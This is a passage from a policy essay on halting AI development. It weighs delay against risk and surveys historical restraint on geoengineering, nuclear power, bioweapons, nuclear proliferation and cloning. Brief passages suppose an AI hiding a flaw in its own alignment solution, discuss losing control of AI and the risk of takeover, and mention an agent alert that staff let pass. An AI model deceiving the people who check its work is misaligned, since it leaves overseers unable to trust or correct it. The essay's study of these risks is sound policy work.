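When *q* is small, the right-hand side is close to *rT*, so a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about *rT*.

If *r* is 0.1% and *T* is 20 years, the threshold is about 2 percentage points, so a 20-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 10% to less than 8%. That looks achievable if researchers used the time reasonably well. But if *r* is 0.5%, the halt would have to remove almost all of that 10%. People who expect AI to prevent wars and pandemics, or who think a long halt would end in tyranny, should therefore be more reluctant to wait.

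### If only people now alive count

The example above gives great weight to future generations. If civilisation could last a million years, postponing the benefits of AI by 20 years loses only 0.002% of that time. Almost all of *r* then comes from dangers that could end civilisation.

For people now alive, 20 years is a large part of a lifetime. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year. Suppose a superintelligence that went well would soon end ageing and disease. Then with each year of delay, about 0.75% of living people would lose nearly everything they stood to gain from it. Adding the 0.1% for other dangers makes *r* about 0.85%.

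| Length of delay | Cut in risk needed, counting future generations | Cut in risk needed, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 points | 0.85 points |
| 5 years | 0.5 points | 4.25 points |
| 20 years | 2 points | 17 points |

If the starting risk were 10%, a 20-year halt could not be worthwhile for people now alive, however much researchers learned. A delay of a year or two could easily be worthwhile by either standard. The higher threshold also depends on AI ending most deaths soon after it arrived. If the chance of that were only one in three, *r* would be about 0.35% and the threshold for a 20-year halt would fall to 7 percentage points.

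Nick Bostrom considers only people now alive in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Someone with 40 years left could expect to live about 1,400 years if medicine kept them as healthy as a 20-year-old. If they cared only about the number of years, surgery would be worthwhile whenever

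(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means accepting up to a 97% chance of death. Someone who thought the longer life only twice as good as the shorter one would accept no more than 50%.

This calculation compares having the surgery now with never having it. A patient who can wait a few years while the surgeons improve may do better still. Even in many of Bostrom's own models, the best plan is to advance quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying the AI.

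The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Patients decide for themselves, whereas a developer would take the risk for everyone, including people who would gladly accept an ordinary lifespan to protect their children from that risk.

### Does safety research need more advanced AI?

Amodei's remark about bacteria can also support an argument against halting now. If researchers in 2023 could learn little about dangerous AI because their models were too weak, researchers in 2026 may be missing problems that only stronger models will show. Stronger models could also help solve those problems, and the agents that solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours suggest how much work such models might do.

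A halt wouldn't take existing models away, however. Scher and colleagues would leave safe ones in use, and researchers could spend years studying them. They would lose only the help of AIs that nobody has built yet, which would be the hardest help to trust. An AI able to solve alignment might also be able to hide a flaw in its solution. People would have to check its work, so they would need some understanding of alignment first.

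Halting early would leave researchers with weaker AI assistants, but halting later would risk passing the point at which they could still control the AI. Bostrom's proposal for a late pause depends on developers recognising the right moment and stopping. In June, however, OpenAI staff saw an alert about their own agents and let the test continue.

### How much time is left?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Paul Christiano said in Toronto the same month that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These are judgments, and forecasters who have just moved their dates years earlier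 could move them back again. But a government that waited for certainty would probably have no time left to act.

If these forecasts are right, the Statement on Superintelligence would have to become law almost immediately, and it has no enforcement plan. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty includes more of the necessary enforcement measures, but governments would have to negotiate it, count the world's chips and train inspectors. They could start by freezing the largest training runs, which only a few companies can carry out, and negotiate the rest of the treaty while the freeze was in place.

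States could threaten sabotage sooner than they could negotiate an agreement. But short timelines would make those threats more dangerous. A government that believed its rival was months away from superintelligence would have little time to check its intelligence reports and a strong incentive to strike first.

Amodei's plan is the quickest to start, and part of it is already under way. If dangerous AI is two years off, halving the pace of progress would give researchers four years instead of two. If it is one year off, the same slowdown would add only one year, and the companies would have to begin before they had a waiver, a law or an agreement with China.

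## Have states and scientists held back powerful technologies before?

A halt would require companies and governments to give up something valuable that they know how to pursue, which many people doubt they would do. There are precedents for such restraint. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, examines three technologies that people avoided or delayed despite large possible benefits: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

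### Taboos, regulations and ethics boards

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the planet's environment to counteract climate change. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. No country has tried it, though Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year of damage by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

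Scientists were the first to hold back geoengineering. Before 2006 they had a taboo against even publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed them, funding agencies followed the scientists' advice, and campaigners fought each proposal. In 2021, for example, Harvard researchers shelved a balloon test in Sweden after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, objected. With so few experiments, governments had little evidence that geoengineering was safe, which gave them a reason not to use it.

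Restraint on geoengineering has little basis in law. The treaties that might apply were written for other purposes, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed. The restraint is also weakening, since ARIA, a British government agency, agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments.

In the United States, costly regulation held back nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No reactor begun after 1978 and before 2013 was completed.

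Heninger estimates what this cost by supposing that nuclear power under better rules would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year.

It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money. Heninger is unsure whether regulators meant to stop construction or had no reason to keep it affordable.

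Other countries have made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italy closed all its reactors by 1990 and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. American restraint may not last. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that governments are loosening nuclear rules to power AI.

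Ethics boards slowed covid vaccine trials. In an ordinary trial, researchers wait for volunteers to catch a disease naturally. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, which takes less time and fewer people. During the pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in a challenge trial, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts estimates that human challenge trials could have produced COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. This estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but the same case study puts the minimum preparation time at eight months. If they had started in January 2020, they would have been ready in September, and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer published its results. Holding back challenge trials may therefore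 have cost almost nothing, at least for the first vaccines.

The boards' incentives explain their caution better than the size of the loss does. Congress created the boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated. A board gets the blame if it approves a harmful trial but little credit for approving a successful one, and researchers can't appeal a refusal.

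### A treaty that one side broke from the start

None of these cases was a race between armed rivals, but biological weapons come closer. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty that included inspections and a ban on research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), which was testimony to Congress, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans the development, production and possession of these weapons but makes nobody responsible for checking compliance.

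A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to 40–50 facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. When anthrax leaked from a military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat.

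Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when the laboratory director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. It was ten times larger than their intelligence agencies had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close it, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and the three main ones were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

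The convention may still have discouraged other countries, since none openly has such a programme. But the United States could survive being cheated for nearly two decades because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that halted AI development while its rival secretly built a superintelligence might have no comparable protection.

### Slowing the spread of the bomb

Some scientists tried to prevent the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success. The United States tested a bomb less than seven years after fission was discovered. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear materials and activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

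*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. One explanation it reports for why the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded more than earlier efforts is that both superpowers had the bomb by then and wanted to keep others from getting it. A plan to stop AI development while the United States is ahead would lock in its lead, so a rival would probably see the plan as unfair.

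Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their bombs and the other members promised not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. More than 50 years later, nine countries have the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors also failed to discover a secret weapons programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War.

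Even so, most countries that considered a nuclear bomb gave up. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts roughly 31–38 programmes that countries started or considered. Ten countries have built a bomb, so about 70% of the programmes never produced one. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its six bombs.

### Why nobody is known to have cloned a person

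People stopped short of human cloning before anyone was known to have succeeded. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned attempts to create a cloned baby, and the United Nations called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005, but the United States has no federal law specifically against human cloning.

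No international inspectors check for human cloning. Governments rely on fertility regulators, funding rules and the near certainty that a scientist who tried it would be disgraced. As far as anyone knows, this has worked for 30 years. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

The temptation to clone humans was weak, however. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most people who want children have safer options. A related taboo against editing the genes of future children lasted only until 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison. The authorities could still act after the violation because it endangered only a few children.

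### Preventing an invention or preventing its spread

Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Most advances in an industry come from a few cities, which need skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys one of these centres, the work usually doesn't move abroad. But once an invention exists, others know it works and can copy the design. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently.

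He concludes that a long halt would not require a global police state. After 1978, the United States built no new nuclear plants for decades. Rules tightened in that one industry while the rest of the economy kept growing, though someone told of the halt in advance might have expected a war or a dictatorship. Most of his examples lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a halt of 1,000 years, but few supporters of a halt need one that long.

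The atomic bomb is an awkward case for Heninger's argument. Attempts to prevent its invention failed, but the treaty to limit its spread mostly worked. Heninger could reply that no government tried to prevent the invention, since the governments that knew about it were at war and afraid that their enemies would build it first. But many people in Washington now similarly fear that China will build advanced AI first.

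His argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because people can't reliably undo the spread of software. Inspectors could check South Africa's records against the uranium it still had, but Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, as well as saved earlier versions, and the developer could hide a copy more easily than a thief could steal one. It would therefore be far easier for countries to verify that a dangerous model had never been trained than to verify that its owner had deleted it.

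### Do people overlook cases of restraint?

Maas thinks people underestimate how often states and companies have held back powerful technologies, because abandoned plans are less well remembered than the weapons countries built. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, wanted one with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. In the early 1990s, the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

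People can also misread a decision to hold back a technology by assuming that the technology would never have worked. Past restraint is then easy to overlook, because few people remember the plan and those who do think there was nothing to restrain.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which he says need further study. The count may be too high. The list includes a 250-year ban on guns in Tokugawa Japan, where villagers owned guns throughout. It also includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that nobody decided to hold back, because nobody thought of it for thousands of years. Maas also accepts that cost or technical doubts ended some projects. His survey is good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but it doesn't show how often people resist a technology that is both profitable and known to work.

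### Who would gain by going ahead?

The table compares the earlier cases with superintelligence on four points.

| Technology | Could those who went ahead keep the gains? | Is it easy to tell from permitted work? | Was the field advanced when restraint began? | Could one violation cause a global disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Only a small share | Yes, at full scale | No | Possibly |
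| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Challenge trials | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Biological weapons | In a war, perhaps | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Only with inspections | Yes | Possibly |
| Human cloning | There was little to gain | Not in the laboratory | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes, if they kept control of it | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it was misaligned |

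The most basic doubt about the three AI Impacts cases is whether anyone who could have gone ahead had enough to gain to be strongly tempted. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says this is often unclear. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but a large country acting alone might gain only about $10 billion a year, or at most 1% of the total. Power companies don't collect the value of cleaner air. Pfizer could have earned billions from an earlier vaccine, but the ethics boards that made the decision would have received none of it.

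AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. When Korzekwa wrote in 2023, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion, and Microsoft had recently put $10 billion into OpenAI. Barnett points out that investors in today's new data centres are counting on AI to keep improving, so they have a strong reason to oppose a halt. He expects AI companies to lobby against one, as they already do against milder rules.

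A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that AI pays off much sooner than nuclear power, since a developer can train and sell a system within a year. Heninger had argued that officials can give up the promised benefits more easily because they can't be sure those benefits will ever arrive. That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is today, because AI agents have since solved Navier–Stokes.

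### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Inspectors would soon notice someone building a nuclear reactor, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a new AI might be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) puts AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of AI chips is as visible as a missile silo, but it could be used for research, a commercial product or a military project.

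Inspectors could look more closely, but they would also learn secrets. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

AI could make this conflict worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run in power and network records might also reveal how a company builds its models. A country that feared this would share less data, and its rival would then demand more access. Scientists preparing for the later ban on all nuclear tests spent two decades testing ways to detect violations. On current forecasts, there may be less time than that to develop such methods for AI.

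### A field that already exists

The taboo on geoengineering took hold when hardly anyone worked on the subject. Korzekwa doubts a taboo would work on AI, which already has a large body of research and many people with careers in it. Maas notes that abandoned projects often had long development plans with nothing to sell along the way, and that a single institution often controlled them. AI developers can sell each model while developing the next, and several companies are competing.

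Governments have tried to restrict software before. Scher and colleagues cite American rules that treated encryption as a military item until 1996. Those rules slowed companies, but the encryption program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. Restrictions on AI research would face the same problem with any method short enough to publish in a few pages.

Heninger expects AI research to slow dramatically under a long halt, because money and talent would leave the field. If he is right, inspectors could enforce a limit on compute much more easily. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the limit could fail within a decade, because people could get around it with home computers. With gains of only 1.2 times a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about six over the same period.

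### When one violation is enough

Past efforts to restrain a technology could succeed without stopping everyone. Two nuclear power plants pose about twice the danger of one, so a country that stops building them reduces its risk even if its neighbour continues. If a single superintelligence could cause a global disaster, a halt only as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left several countries with nuclear weapons, would still fail.

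Suppose that 20 countries or companies could build a superintelligence, and that each has a 1% chance per year of doing so despite a halt. On average, about two of them would break the halt within ten years, which would be a fine record for most treaties. But the chance that nobody would break it is

0.99^(20 × 10) ≈ 0.13,

so there would be an 87% chance of at least one superintelligence. If inspectors caught and stopped 90% of the attempts in time, this would fall to about 18%. Discovering a violation after 14 years, as in the Soviet case, would be useless. Inspectors would have to find the project during construction or training, when stopping it would still help.

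### The features that AI shares

AI does have some of the features that made earlier technologies easier to restrain. A large training run needs far more specialised equipment than a biological weapon, and a few suppliers control most of that equipment. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States and China also lead the field, so an agreement between them would cover most of the developers that matter. Both countries accept little intrusive inspection today, but Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

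Accidents can also change what people are willing to accept. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the Tuskegee study helped lead to ethics boards. The Hugging Face break-in could have a similar effect, and it has already contributed to Amodei's change of mind. But nobody can easily control what the public concludes from an accident. After Fukushima, Germany closed its reactors and burned more coal, which killed more people than the nuclear accident had.

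Scientists could also have considerable influence, as they did over geoengineering, though AI researchers are more divided and many work for the companies that would have to stop. Several earlier technologies were easy to hold back because the temptation to pursue them was weak, and with the others, restraint could occasionally fail without leading to disaster, but AI mostly lacks these advantages.

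These differences favour acting early. Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, even if they don't yet want a halt. This would cost them relatively little now. If they wait until chips are everywhere and a dangerous model exists, they will have to stop the model from spreading rather than from being built, and they may not know in advance when that point will come.
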